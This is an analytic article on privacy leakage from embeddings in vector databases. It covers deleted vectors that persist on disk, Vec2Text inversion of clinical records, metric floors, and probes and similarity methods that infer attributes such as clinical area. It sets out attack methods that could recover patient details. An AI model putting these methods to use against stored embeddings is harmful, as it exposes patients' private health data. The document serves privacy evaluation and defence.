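In *Ghost Vectors*, Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026) recovered many personal details from embeddings, even though their reconstructions had low ROUGE-L scores. The paper is mainly about deletion in vector databases, many of which search through a graph that links each vector to its near neighbours. When a user deletes a record, the software typically marks it as deleted and hides it from searches, but leaves the vector on disk.

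The researchers loaded 5,000 Wikipedia texts into each of three systems and deleted 500 using the system's normal delete function where it had one. ChromaDB no longer returned the deleted records, but the researchers could still read all 500 vectors, almost unchanged, from its index file. The index type they tested in FAISS, a search library, has no delete function. They could not extract vectors from Weaviate, the third system, but inferred that its vectors persisted because the database grew after the deletion. Old backups also still contain the vectors, even if the live system later removes them.

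The researchers then ran Vec2Text on deleted vectors, using the published model for the GTR-base encoder without training it on clinical text. After reducing words to their dictionary forms, they counted a clinical detail as recovered only if the same string appeared in the output.

| Text | Records | ROUGE-L | Details recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia articles | 500 | 0.207 | Entities from 9 of the 50 most distinctive records |
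| Wikipedia biographies of living people | 98 | 0.185 | 25.5% of people's names, 46.4% of places |
| Synthetic clinical records | 1,000 | 0.085 | 49.9% of surnames, 73.4% of genders, 28.0% of diagnoses |
| Synthetic patient histories (Synthea) | 1,000 | 0.290 | 100% of age and gender markers |
| MIMIC-III notes | 100 | 0.005–0.009 | None reported |

ROUGE-L depends little on the details that matter most to a patient, as the synthetic clinical records show. If a record and its reconstruction each have 40 words and share only a first name, a surname and a word for the patient's gender, ROUGE-L is 0.075, but the patient would still be identifiable. The attack recovered 65.0% of first names, 6.2% of physicians' names, 3.4% of drugs, and no dates of birth or record numbers.

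The attack recovered almost no wording from the MIMIC-III notes. Chakraborttii and colleagues attribute this to the inversion model, which had been trained on Wikipedia-style text. Training it further on 43,324 pairs from MTSamples, a public collection of sample medical reports, together with repeated MIMIC-III examples, raised ROUGE-L to 0.077. A search that kept eight candidate texts at a time raised it to 0.232 on what the study calls the retained records. The stored vectors had not changed, so the first score had understated what an attacker could recover from them.

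The researchers did not train a classifier to predict clinical area from the MIMIC-III vectors, so the score of 0.005 does not show whether a classifier could use them to tell a cardiology note from a psychiatric one. In the same study, they did use classifiers on deleted image embeddings, without rebuilding any image. The classifier identified the right person among 158 for 99% of face images, and the right one of two tissue types for all 50 deleted pathology images. With two specialised medical image encoders, however, the classifiers failed to separate the classes. These image results do not predict what would happen with clinical notes, but a similar test on the notes would have been easy to run.

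### How far the *Ghost Vectors* figures can be trusted

The surname result is the strongest. To test how often Vec2Text produces a correct name by luck, Chakraborttii and colleagues gave it 200 vectors of random noise. It put a person's name in 42% of the outputs, but none of those names matched a surname in the test data, so luck is unlikely to explain why it found the right surname in half of the clinical records.

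Gender is much easier to guess. If half the patients are women, always answering "female" is right half the time, so the embedding accounts for much less than the full 73.4% recovery rate. The study compares this rate with the 0% recovered from encrypted vectors. That comparison makes the attack look more informative than it was, because an attacker with no vector could still guess.

The 28.0% for diagnoses is harder to interpret. If the generator chose from a short list of diagnoses, lucky matches would be common. But the matching rule also misses correct answers. The researchers shortened some terms before embedding, for example from "acute myocardial infarction" to "AMI", and an output of "heart attack" would match neither form. A wrong diagnosis can also fall in the right clinical area, such as "heart failure" for a heart attack. The share of records with a recognisable clinical area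 could therefore be well above 28%, although the study did not measure it.

These figures are limited evidence about real patients because software generated the records. The records contain fixed kinds of content, such as a complaint, a diagnosis and a set of drugs, which makes their structure easier to reproduce than a doctor's shorthand. The researchers describe the results as approximately an upper bound for structured clinical text when the inversion model suits the text.

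The MIMIC-III figures are even less certain. The reported improvement from further training is 0.005 to 0.077 in the main text, 0.009 to 0.077 in one table, and 0.009 to 0.052 in the limitations section. The study also does not define the retained records behind the 0.232 score. They may be the 20 records left after the researchers trained one variant on 80 of the 100, or they may be a selection of the more successful cases. If any of them were also used for training, memorised text would have raised the score.

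The origin of the notes is also unclear. Chakraborttii and colleagues say the notes came from the MIMIC-III Demo, an open-access sample covering 100 patients. But the Demo contains no free-text notes, according to Johnson, Pollard and Mark's *MIMIC-III Clinical Database Demo* (2019) and MIT's *MIMIC-III demo* page. The researchers may have used the full database or composed text from the Demo's structured fields. These two kinds of text would differ greatly in how hard they are to reconstruct, so the low score is weak evidence about real clinical notes.

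The study also concludes that an attacker does not need to know which encoder produced the vectors, because the reconstructed Wikipedia texts scored as similar in meaning to the originals according to three other encoders. This tests the quality of the output, but the vectors under attack still came from GTR-base. The attack's ROUGE-L on OpenAI embeddings was only 0.020.

Finally, the study treats entity recovery of at least 20% as meaningful and calls this threshold consistent with the Safe Harbor rule under HIPAA, the US health privacy law. Safe Harbor contains no such percentage. It requires removing 18 specific identifiers, as Physicians Practice's *HIPAA's De-identification Guidance* explains. The other way to de-identify records, Expert Determination, requires an expert to find that the risk of identifying someone is very small. Hunton's *HHS Publishes Guidance on How to De-Identify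 Protected Health Information* quotes HHS, the US health department, as saying that there is "no explicit numerical level of identification risk" that meets this standard. The 20% threshold is the researchers' own choice, and a recovery rate below it would not make a database compliant.

### Scores that unrelated texts would get

A reconstruction score can be above zero even when the attack has extracted no information about the text, because any two English texts are likely to share words such as "the" and "of". A result therefore means little until it is compared with the score an uninformative output would get, called the floor.

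Chakraborttii and colleagues measured a baseline for reconstruction scores by adding increasing amounts of noise to the vectors of 500 Wikipedia texts. At the highest noise levels, the vectors had no measurable similarity to the originals, but Vec2Text still produced fluent, generic text that scored 0.073 on ROUGE-L. Text reconstructed from the clean vectors scored 0.207, so about a third of the clean-vector score requires no information from the vector.

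The floor changes how large an effect appears. In the same study, storing each number in the vector as a single bit lowered ROUGE-L from 0.207 to 0.123, which the researchers report as 59% of the original quality. Subtracting the floor of 0.073 from both scores reduces that figure to 37%.

A floor measured on one kind of text may not apply to another. The synthetic clinical records scored 0.085, close to the Wikipedia floor, yet the attack recovered half of their surnames. The MIMIC-III notes scored far below 0.073, perhaps because medical shorthand contains few of the common words that generic English would match by chance. Each collection needs its own floor, which researchers can find by scoring each output against the wrong original.

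BERTScore gives even unrelated text a much higher score. Chakraborttii and colleagues found an average of 0.606 for 500 pairs of unrelated Wikipedia phrases. Their attack recovered a quarter of the names from biographies of living people, even though the reconstructions scored 0.585, lower than the average for unrelated phrases.

The developers of BERTScore acknowledge the problem in release notes carried by PyUp, a site that tracks software packages: good and bad outputs receive very similar numbers. Their remedy is to rescale each score $s$ using a floor $b$ that they calculated in advance:

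$$s'=\frac{s-b}{1-b}$$

In an example from the documentation for *bert-score 0.3.13*, rescaling lowers a score from 0.959 to 0.759, which implies a floor of about 0.83 for the language model used, roberta-large. Elaasar and Lopes used the same model, and their BERTScores for ordinary prose ranged from 87.4 to 97.9 out of 100. If these are raw scores, the lowest rescales to about 25. The floor in *Ghost Vectors* is 0.606, so BERTScores from the two studies cannot be compared directly.

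### When the language model is guessing

Most inversion attacks use a language model to write the output, which can produce plausible text without using the vector. Given the words "Patient admitted with crushing", a model trained on medical notes would probably continue with "chest pain". If the original also says "chest pain", the score goes up even though the model would have written those words without the vector.

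Tragoudaras and colleagues showed in an experiment how such guesses can look like leakage. They took Wikipedia sentences from the encoders' training data and had a language model write two versions of each, one with placeholders in place of the names and one with different names. One original sentence said that the German general Erwin Rommel was born in Heidenheim, near Ulm, and the renamed version said that Karl was born in Munich, near Augsburg. The encoder embedded only the placeholder version. The researchers then measured how likely their GEIA attack model was to produce the original sentence and the renamed version, with and without that embedding.

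The table gives the results for one encoder, Sentence-RoBERTa, as average log-likelihoods per token. Values closer to zero mean that the model assigns the text a higher probability.

| Words measured | Embedding supplied | Original | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole sentence | Yes | −5.15 | −5.61 |
| Whole sentence | No | −4.83 | −5.44 |
| Replaced words only | Yes | −10.40 | −13.33 |
| Replaced words only | No | −11.05 | −11.26 |

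The attack model assigned higher probability to the original sentences than to the alternatives when given the embedding, but the gap was even wider without it. The difference therefore came from the model and doesn't show that the embedding revealed the missing names. One possible reason is that the alternatives were less natural. The one about Karl, for example, places Bavaria in the Austro-Hungarian Empire.

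For the replaced words alone, the embedding did make a difference. Tragoudaras and colleagues conclude that it carried information from the encoder's training data, since the text with placeholders did not contain the names. Their figures better support a weaker conclusion. The embedding made the original names only slightly more likely, and most of the gap arose because it made the alternatives much less likely. In the Rommel example, the value for the original names rose only from −11.2 to −11.13, while the value for the alternatives fell from −10.14 to −13.85. Clues left in the sentence, such as the date and the distance between the towns, may have contributed to this.

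Even if the encoder had memorized the names, the attack would have recovered them from the encoder's training data, not from the embedded text. A public encoder is unlikely to have seen a hospital's private notes, so a name it supplied for one of them would probably belong to somebody else. An entity count that accepted any person's name would still record it as a leak.

Researchers can separate guesses from leakage by running the same attack without an embedding, or with the embedding of a different text. Li, Xu and Song ran a check of this kind, the first-word test, alongside GEIA. Elaasar and Lopes acknowledge that they ran neither control. Guessing is unlikely to explain many of their exact matches, which required every word to be right, but it could explain a larger share of their partial scores, particularly on the more formulaic health questions.

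## Inferring an attribute without recovering the text

Since reconstruction scores are a poor guide to whether a vector reveals a note's clinical area, researchers can test for the area directly.

### What counts as attribute inference

Let $x$ be a text, $\phi(x)$ its embedding and $s$ one of its attributes, with values in a fixed list $\mathcal{S}$. Attribute inference is any procedure $f$ that turns the embedding into a guess from that list:

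$$\hat{s}=f(\phi(x)),\qquad \hat{s}\in\mathcal{S}$$

For the chest-pain note, the list might be a hospital's 40 clinical areas, and the guess is right if it is "cardiology".

Song and Raghunathan distinguish attribute inference from embedding inversion, which recovers words of the text, and from membership inference, which tests whether a text was in the encoder's training data. A hospital that uses a public encoder has normally contributed no notes to its training, so membership inference would have none to detect. An attacker could still try attribute inference on every note the hospital embeds. Re-identification goes further by linking a record to a particular person. Knowing that an anonymous note concerns cardiology is not enough to identify the patient.

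An inversion attack that fails to recover the text can still reveal an attribute of it. In *Towards Sentence Level Inference Attack Against Pre-trained Language Models*, Gu, Kabir and colleagues (2023) tried to reconstruct the clinical phrase "abdominal ultrasound of a single pregnant uterus or first fetus". Their attack produced "abdominal ultrasound of pregnant pregnancy first". The wording is wrong, but a reader learns that the patient is pregnant and can guess that the note belongs to obstetrics. The example doesn't show how often this happens with an ordinary vector database, because Gu and colleagues mainly attacked embeddings with a separate vector for each token, which give an attacker more information than a single vector for the whole sentence.

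### Probes, label names and neighbours

An attacker with labelled texts can train a probe to infer an attribute from an embedding. In Song and Raghunathan's version, the attacker embeds the labelled texts, trains a classifier on the resulting vectors and labels, and applies it to the stored vector $e$. The classifier can be as simple as a linear probe, which has a list of weights $w_s$ and a constant $b_s$ for each label $s$ and picks the label with the highest $w_s\cdot e+b_s$.

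Song and Raghunathan tested whether an attacker could infer a sentence's author from its embedding, using sentences from books by 100 to 800 authors. The attacker had only 10 to 50 labelled sentences per author, and a guess counted as correct if the true author was among the top five. Linear probes did best on embeddings from contrastive training. A neural network trained on the sentences themselves, with the same labels, did worst, so the embeddings were more useful than the text to an attacker with few examples.

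They kept the number of labels small because they thought large labelled sets were unrealistic for sensitive attributes. Clinical area is an exception, because public medical reports sorted by specialty can supply the labels.

Without labelled examples, an attacker can compare the stored vector with the embeddings of the label names. Zhu, Shao and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Privacy Risks of Embeddings Induced by Large Language Models*, choose the label with the highest cosine similarity:

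$$\hat{s}=\arg\max_{s\in\mathcal{S}}\cos\big(e,\phi(\text{name of }s)\big)$$

The chest-pain note had the invented vector (4, 3), which becomes $e=(0.8,\,0.6)$ when scaled to length 1. Suppose the encoder gives "cardiology" the vector (1, 0) and "dermatology" the vector (0, 1). All three vectors have length 1, so the cosine is just the sum of the products:

$$\cos(e,\text{cardiology})=0.8\times1+0.6\times0=0.8$$
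$$\cos(e,\text{dermatology})=0.8\times0+0.6\times1=0.6$$

The attacker answers "cardiology", having seen no other note.

This method normally requires the encoder that produced the stored vectors, because the label names must be embedded in the same vector space. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* avoids that requirement by training a translator on two collections of vectors, one from an unknown encoder and one from a known encoder, with no text in common. The researchers then translated the unknown encoder's vectors and compared them with label names embedded by the known encoder.

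Label names are often a poor guide to a text's attributes, because a name has one or two words and its vector may be far from those of the texts it describes. In the same study, the closest of 19 topic names was correct for only 24% to 34% of tweets, even when the same encoder produced both the tweet and topic vectors.

A third option is to infer the attribute from a vector's neighbours. The chest-pain note has a similarity of 0.97 with the other heart note and 0.25 with the rash note, so an attacker who knows those two labels would again answer "cardiology". In practice, the attacker would take a vote among several close neighbours. An attacker who has only unnamed clusters may be able to name a whole cluster by recognising one note in it, perhaps their own.

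### How much information a label needs

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits, where one bit settles a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. Naming one of 40 clinical areas takes an average of $\log_2 40\approx5.3$ bits if all areas are equally common, and fewer if some are more common than others. If half of all notes came from one area and the rest were spread evenly over the other 39, the average would be 3.6 bits.

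Specifying a note's exact wording takes far more bits than specifying its clinical area. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 32-token note could require up to 479 bits. Real notes are more predictable, but even if a good language model could narrow each token to 16 equally likely choices, the wording would still take 128 bits, about 24 times as many as the area.

The difference between inferring an attribute and recovering the text matters most when a vector holds very little information. An encoder that can produce only 1,024 different vectors conveys at most 10 bits per note. It could still reveal the clinical area every time by giving each of the 40 areas its own set of about 25 vectors. But if $2^{128}$ notes were equally likely, an attacker who saw the vector would guess the exact wording with probability at most $2^{-118}$.

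Mutual information measures how much one thing reveals about another. For the clinical area $S$ and the embedding $E$ it is

$$I(S;E)=H(S)-H(S\mid E)$$

where $H(S)$ is the uncertainty about the area before seeing the vector and $H(S\mid E)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, state the data-processing inequality: no calculation on data can increase its mutual information with something else. An encoder computes the vector $E$ from the text $X$, and an inversion attack computes the rebuilt text $\hat{X}$ from $E$, so

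$$I(S;\hat{X})\le I(S;E)\le I(S;X)$$

If a note rebuilt from a vector reveals more about the clinical area than the attacker already knew, the vector must have contained that information. If the rebuilt note reveals nothing about the area, the vector may still contain information about it that the attack lost. The vector cannot contain more about the area than the original note did.

The inequality does not show that a vector contains the clinical area. Five bits is a small amount, but an encoder could use its capacity for something else, such as the length of the note. The inequality also does not rank particular methods by accuracy, as Zhu and colleagues' results illustrate. They compared vectors from the encoder BGE-Large-en directly with label names, then rebuilt the texts with a language model, embedded the rebuilt texts and compared those vectors with the label names.

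| Attribute | Stored vector, compared directly | Rebuilt text, embedded with the same encoder | Rebuilt text, embedded with E5-Large-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality | 95.3% | 94.1% | 94.1% |
| Occupation | 95.0% | 92.2% | 94.0% |
| Legal term | 76.4% | 55.1% | 54.5% |
| Criminal charge | 71.6% | 52.7% | 52.4% |
| Birth date | 74.2% | 58.1% | 75.6% |

For criminal charges, the attacker scored 19 percentage points lower when rebuilding the text first than when using the stored vector directly, so judging the risk by the rebuilt text would have underestimated it. Birth dates are the exception, because with the E5 encoder the rebuilt text scored slightly higher than the stored vector. The rebuilt text can't have contained more information about the birth date than the vector, so the direct comparison must have left some of the vector's information unused.

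When one encoder, Stella, embedded the tweets, the vectors matched the right topic name 28% of the time. After translation into another encoder's format, the same vectors matched 38% of the time. The translator's only information about those tweets was their vectors, so the topic can be inferred from Stella's vectors more often than the 28% suggests.

### Information that is present but hard to use

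The amount of information in an intact vector does not fully explain why a probe can succeed on it when inversion fails. Two different texts rarely share an embedding, so an attacker with unlimited time could in principle try every text until one matched. In terms of mutual information, the vector therefore contains the wording as well as the clinical area. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) similarly observes that representations from BERT, a widely used language model, contain exactly the same information as the sentence but are much easier for later models to use.

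Xu and colleagues propose a measure that takes account of this difficulty. They fix a set $\mathcal{V}$ of predictors that the attacker is able to use, for example all linear probes. The usable information about the area is then

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(E\to S)=H_{\mathcal{V}}(S)-H_{\mathcal{V}}(S\mid E)$$

The first term is the lowest average surprise that a predictor in the set can achieve without the vector, and the second is the lowest with it. Surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer. With 40 equally common areas and no vector, the best predictor gives each area a probability of 1/40, for a surprise of 5.3 bits. If a linear probe with the vector always gave the correct area a probability of one half, the surprise would be 1 bit and the usable information 4.3 bits.

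Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase with computation. That would explain how Song and Raghunathan's probes could do better with embeddings than a network could with the sentences themselves. The encoder had already largely arranged the sentences by what they had in common, so the probes needed only a few labels. Recovering exact wording from the same vector takes a large inversion model and often many rounds of correction.

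### Extreme cases

A stored vector can reveal an attribute of a note without revealing its wording. Suppose a database holds 40 numbers for each note, all zero except for a 1 in the position of its clinical area. Anyone who knows the order of the areas can read the area with certainty, but nobody can recover the wording, because every cardiology note has the same vector. An inversion model could at best write a typical cardiology note, which would score close to the floor. The database would therefore pass a privacy test based only on reconstruction scores, even though it reveals every patient's clinical area.

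Now suppose the database instead stores a 64-bit hash, a number that a fixed formula computes from the exact text. Changing one letter changes the hash unpredictably, so the hashes of two cardiology notes are no more alike than those of a cardiology note and a dermatology note. The hash has 12 times as many bits as are needed to name the area, but a probe trained on other notes' hashes would predict the area no better than the base rate.

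That changes if the attacker has candidate texts to hash and compare with the stored number. An attacker who knows the encoder can check guesses against an embedding in much the same way. Even with a million candidates, the chance that any wrong one matches the stored number is about 1 in 18 trillion. A match reveals both the wording and the area, so a hash protects short, formulaic notes poorly.

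A properly encrypted vector also resists this, because the software encrypts it with a secret key and fresh randomness, so an attacker without the key cannot repeat the calculation on a candidate text. Xu and colleagues use encrypted messages to show how their measure, usable information, differs from mutual information. Intercepted messages have high mutual information with an opponent's plans, because unlimited computing power could decrypt them, but almost no usable information for a reader without the key. Ordinary similarity search would also fail on encrypted vectors, so encryption in practice involves compromises.

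### Why a searchable embedding keeps the subject

An ordinary embedding is more like the vector of 40 areas than like a hash, because a hash is useless for similarity search. When a doctor looks for notes similar to a given one, the database returns the notes with the closest vectors. In a nearest-neighbour attack, the attacker runs the same search and reads the labels of the results. If the closest other note belongs to the same clinical area 85% of the time, an attacker who knows those labels will infer the area with 85% accuracy. Any change to the vectors that defeated this attack would also make the search worse at finding notes from the same area.

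Training can also make an attribute easier to infer. Song and Raghunathan point out that texts with a shared but unrecorded property, such as their author, often occur in the same context. Contrastive training on such contexts therefore tends to group texts by that property, even without labels.

Hua, Chen and colleagues (2026) encountered this constraint when they designed the private search system in *Pointing the Way, Hiding the Destination*. A user's software sends the owner of a document collection a short code computed from the query, with added noise, and the owner returns a list of candidate documents. The noise makes similar queries hard to tell apart, but queries on different topics remain distinguishable because they must lead to different documents. According to Hua and colleagues, hiding the topic as well would require cryptographic calculations over the whole collection, which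 would take much more computation.

They attacked the original embeddings, the 256-bit codes, and the same codes with noise added. They call the code a hash, but unlike the scrambled hash described above, it gives similar texts similar codes. The table's first row gives the share of 100 passages whose rebuilt text had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with the original. The other rows give macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each label.

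| Target of the attack | Original embedding | Code without noise | Code with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text close in meaning to the original | 92% | 59% | 25% |
| Topic of a news story | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Sentiment of a film review | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Author of a newsgroup post, out of 50 | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.17 |

Shortening the vector and adding noise reduced successful reconstructions by almost three quarters but lowered the topic score by only 4%. The authorship score fell by more than half. We would expect this pattern if an embedding designed for search mainly keeps information about a text's subject. The rows use different collections of text, which may explain some of the contrast.

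The link between search and leakage also appears in image embeddings, which Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied in *Semantic Leakage from Image Embeddings*. Three of them had earlier built ALGEN, the inversion method that needs few leaked pairs. For their new attack, SLImE, they reduced the captions of public images to short tags, such as "man, rides, horse", and trained a search tool to find the tags that fit an image's vector. They then converted the victim's vectors into the attacker's format with ALGEN's one-step matrix and looked up the closest tags. A language model turned the tags into a caption.

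The search tool seldom found exactly the right tags, with scores below 0.25. Chen and colleagues then also accepted any of the $m$ tags closest in meaning to a correct one. The F1 score rose with $m$ and levelled off at about 50 tags, reaching up to 0.8. Exact matching counts "person on horseback" as a miss for "man rides horse", although the tag reveals what the picture shows. Chen and colleagues conclude that information can leak without exact reconstruction. The vector only has to stay in the right neighbourhood, and encoders trained for search are meant to keep it there.

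The figure of 0.8 measures agreement with the tags that the attacker would have found using their own encoder, so it mainly shows that the conversion preserved the neighbourhood. Agreement with tags from the images' real captions was substantially lower. A neighbourhood of 50 tags is also a lenient criterion. Another test is closer to inferring clinical area because it concerns a coarse property, the overall scene. Models that can interpret images used the recovered clues to describe the scene with F1 scores of about 0.75 to 0.88, although some of them identified almost none of the exact relations between objects.

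Chen and colleagues also report that a single leaked pair was enough to produce captions with ROUGE-L scores above 20. Captions of everyday photographs share many words, so a generic caption might earn part of that score. The study supports the explanation of why embeddings leak their subject, but its figures cannot be used to predict how often a note's clinical area would leak.

### When labels and meaning diverge

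The argument from search applies to subjects as the encoder groups them, but a hospital may group its notes differently. Clinical areas overlap, so one hospital might file the chest-pain note under cardiology and another under emergency medicine. If a hospital filed half of such notes under each, with nothing in the text to show which, even someone reading the notes could label only half of them correctly on average. A probe that reached 50% accuracy on these notes would be doing as well as the text allows.

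Labels can also reflect billing rather than the medical content of a visit. Suppose a dermatologist examines a patient on the cardiology ward and the hospital bills the visit to cardiology. A probe that predicted "dermatology" would be marked wrong even though the visit was for dermatology, so the measured accuracy would understate the leakage.

If every cardiology note at one hospital begins with the same template heading, a probe may learn to recognise the heading and ignore the medical content. An attacker inside that hospital could still exploit this, so the leakage is real. But the result might not hold at another hospital, or after software removes the headings. Researchers can check by training the probe on one hospital's notes and testing it on another's.

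Attributes with little connection to a text's topic may be only weakly encoded in its embedding. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, direct comparison identified nationality for 95% of biographies but blood pressure for only 43% of emergency triage notes. Two notes about the same complaint can have similar embeddings even if one records a blood pressure of 120 and the other 150.

Song and Raghunathan inferred authorship from few examples, even though it sounds like a matter of style. Their encoders had learned from neighbouring sentences in books, and sentences from one book share characters and settings as well as an author. An attribute can therefore leak because it correlates with the subject of the text, so a hospital cannot assume that an attribute is safe just because nobody searches for it.

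### Correcting for the base rate

Suppose 22% of a hospital's notes are from its largest clinical area, so that always naming that area gives a base rate of 22%. A corrected score shows how much of the remaining distance to perfect accuracy a probe covers:

$$\text{corrected score}=\frac{\text{accuracy}-\text{base rate}}{1-\text{base rate}}$$

For a probe with 81% accuracy, this gives

$$\frac{0.81-0.22}{1-0.22}=\frac{0.59}{0.78}\approx0.76$$

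A score of 0 means the probe is no better than always naming the largest area, and a score of 1 means it is always right. A probe can have higher accuracy than another and still be much less informative. If 88% of patients do not have a certain disease, a probe that predicts its presence or absence with 90% accuracy has a corrected score of only 0.17.

The corrected score can hide serious leakage for patients in rare areas. For example, a probe might correctly label 85 of 90 cardiology notes and 6 of 10 psychiatry notes. Its accuracy is 91%, barely above the base rate of 90%, and its corrected score is 0.10. But 6 of the 11 notes it labels as psychiatry are correct, so a note with that label has a 55% chance of being psychiatric, compared with 10% for a note picked at random.

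Balanced accuracy makes this visible. It is the share of correct answers within each area, averaged over the areas so that each counts equally:

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{85}{90}+\frac{6}{10}\right)\approx0.77$$

Always answering "cardiology" would give a balanced accuracy of 0.5, since it gets every cardiology note right and every psychiatry note wrong. With 40 areas, a constant answer would score 0.025. Because a sensitive area may contain few notes, a privacy test should report balanced accuracy alongside the corrected score, and preferably the result for each area.

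The base rate is the right comparison for an attacker who has only the vectors. An attacker who also knows which ward a note came from can already guess the area well. *Conditional probing* (2021) measures what the vector adds by training one probe on the baseline information, such as the ward, and another on that information plus the vector, then taking the difference in performance. If the ward alone gave 70% accuracy and the ward with the vector gave 85%, the vector would have added 15 percentage points.

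### Why a failed probe does not prove absence

If a probe predicts an attribute well on unseen notes, and no patient has notes in both the training and test sets, an attacker with similar resources could infer that attribute too. If the probe fails, there are several possible explanations.

The probe may be too simple. Suppose the cardiology notes lie at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the dermatology notes at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). No straight line separates the two areas, so a linear probe can get at most three of the four positions right. Multiplying the two coordinates gives 1 for every cardiology note and −1 for every dermatology note, so a slightly more flexible probe that uses this product would make no mistakes. Xu and colleagues define usable information relative to a chosen set of predictors, so a result for linear probes doesn't show what other predictors could do. Encrypted vectors are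 the extreme case, since every ordinary probe fails on them but anyone with the key can read everything.

A more flexible probe needs more data, because it can memorise its training examples instead of finding a pattern that holds for new ones. Xu and colleagues prove an upper limit on the error in estimating usable information from a sample. For many kinds of predictor, this limit is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as many labelled notes.

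The test set may also be too small. With 100 test notes and a true accuracy of 27%, the measured accuracy will typically be off by four or five percentage points in either direction. The probe could easily score 22%, the base rate in the earlier example, even though it had learned something.

Hua and colleagues reduce these risks by trying a linear model, a small neural network and a set of decision trees. They choose the best classifier on separate validation data and average the final results over five splits of the data. Even so, a low score would show only that these classifiers did poorly with that number of labels.

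If a probe fails to predict an attribute from the embeddings, researchers can narrow down the explanation by training a classifier on the original notes with the same labels. If the classifier also fails, the labels may be unreliable or too few, or the notes may not contain the attribute. If it succeeds, the encoder has either discarded the attribute or stored it in a form that the probe could not use.

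## How much of the clinical content can be inferred: the evidence

Clinical labels can be broad or narrow. From broadest to narrowest, the chest-pain note can be labelled by clinical area (cardiology), group of diagnoses (ischaemic heart disease) or single diagnosis (acute myocardial infarction). The most detailed evidence from medical embeddings is about single diagnoses, which hospitals already record as codes that researchers can use as labels. There is less evidence about clinical area.

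### Clinical area

MTSamples labels its reports by specialty, so it would be easy to use for directly testing a probe for clinical area. There appear to be few recent tests of this kind. Researchers do classify medical reports by specialty, but they usually give the classifier the text rather than its embedding.

*Enhancing Medical Specialty Assignment to Patients using NLP Techniques* (2023) compares a neural network trained on medical transcriptions, or on keywords from them, with two language models fine-tuned for the same task. Fine-tuning adjusts a model to the labels, which an attacker with stored vectors cannot do because the encoder produced those vectors without that adjustment. *BRIDGE* (2025), a collection of clinical tests for language models, includes a task of classifying MTSamples reports by category. A good result on either task would show that the text reveals the specialty,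 but not that a stored vector does.

In the *BRIDGE* task, a category can be a specialty or a type of document, and a report can have more than one. A cardiologist's discharge summary might therefore carry the label "cardiology", "discharge summary" or both. If a test allowed only one label per report, a probe could identify the specialty correctly and still be marked wrong.

*Quantification of BERT Diagnosis Generalizability Across Medical Specialties Using Semantic Dataset Distance* (2020) embedded 5,020 randomly chosen MIMIC notes with SciBERT, a language model trained on scientific articles, and plotted the embeddings in two dimensions. The notes clustered mainly by type, such as nursing notes and physician notes. A second plot showed sentences that mentioned a cancer, heart or lung diagnosis, and these also separated more by note type than by specialty. The heart and lung sentences were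 harder to tell from each other than from the cancer sentences.

This is weak evidence that an attacker would fail to infer the specialty. The second plot shows only the directions in which the vectors vary most, but a probe could use smaller differences in any of the 768 numbers in a SciBERT vector. SciBERT also lacks the contrastive training that makes an encoder useful for search, so it does not represent well the encoders used with today's vector databases.

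Khodadad, Astaraki and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Domain Specification of Embedding Models in Medicine*, show how much that training matters. Their benchmark has 51 tasks, and in 12 of them an algorithm called k-means sorts medical texts into clusters by their vectors alone, without seeing any labels. The score, called the V-measure, compares the clusters with the true labels. If $S$ is a text's label and $K$ its cluster, then

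$$V=\frac{2\,I(S;K)}{H(S)+H(K)}$$

where $I$ is mutual information and $H$ is uncertainty, both in bits. The score is 0 if the clusters reveal nothing about the labels and 1 if they match them perfectly. The table gives the average over the 12 tasks, with the standard deviation.

| Encoder | Trained on medical text | Contrastive training | V-measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bio-ClinicalBERT | Yes | No | 0.06 ± 0.06 |
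| SciBERT | Partly | No | 0.06 ± 0.05 |
| BERT | No | No | 0.10 ± 0.11 |
| GTE-base | No | Yes | 0.28 ± 0.24 |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | No | Yes | 0.30 ± 0.21 |
| MedEmbed | Yes | Yes | 0.36 ± 0.28 |
| MedTE | Yes | Yes | 0.38 ± 0.24 |

Suppose a hospital had 40 equally common clinical areas and k-means sorted its notes into 40 equally large clusters. With a V-measure of 0.38, knowing a note's cluster would provide 2.0 of the 5.3 bits needed to identify its area, which is like narrowing the choice from 40 areas to about ten. With a V-measure of 0.06, the choice would narrow only to about 32.

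The labels behind these averages include authors' keywords, categories from the source and the search terms that found the document. They may be broader or narrower than a clinical area, so the averages are not scores for clinical area. The large standard deviations also mean that an encoder can separate the labels well in one collection and hardly at all in another.

The clustering scores apply to an attacker who has only vectors. An attacker who also has labelled notes could do better by training a probe, which is fitted to the differences that separate the labels, whereas k-means groups vectors by their largest differences, which can include note type. Average macro F1 on the benchmark's classification tasks ranged from 0.58 to 0.72, but these scores don't measure how much better the attacker could do, because Khodadad and colleagues describe fine-tuning each encoder on the training texts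 before training the classifier.

The closest benchmark evidence on clinical area is a plot of Wikipedia texts about diseases, coloured by disease and body system. Khodadad and colleagues report that their own encoder, MedTE, placed the texts in distinct clusters with minimal overlap. But an encyclopedia article usually covers one disease, whereas a hospital note may mention half a dozen.

Medical encoders may also make clinical notes easier to label. Khodadad and colleagues trained MedTE partly on 311,400 pairs from MIMIC-IV, each pairing the history of a patient's illness with the main complaint. The training moves the vector of a long history towards the vector of a phrase such as "chest pain". That helps a doctor who searches by complaint, and it would equally help an attacker who compares stored vectors with the vectors of complaint names.

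### Body sites, triage notes and clinical trials

In an early attack on medical text, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2020) inferred which part of the body a patient's disease affected, an attribute close to clinical area. *Privacy Risks of General-Purpose Language Models* reports about 75% accuracy from BERT embeddings of medical descriptions, assuming an attacker with almost no prior knowledge. How impressive that figure is depends on how many body parts were possible and how common each was. The result is now mainly of historical interest because organisations rarely choose plain BERT for search.

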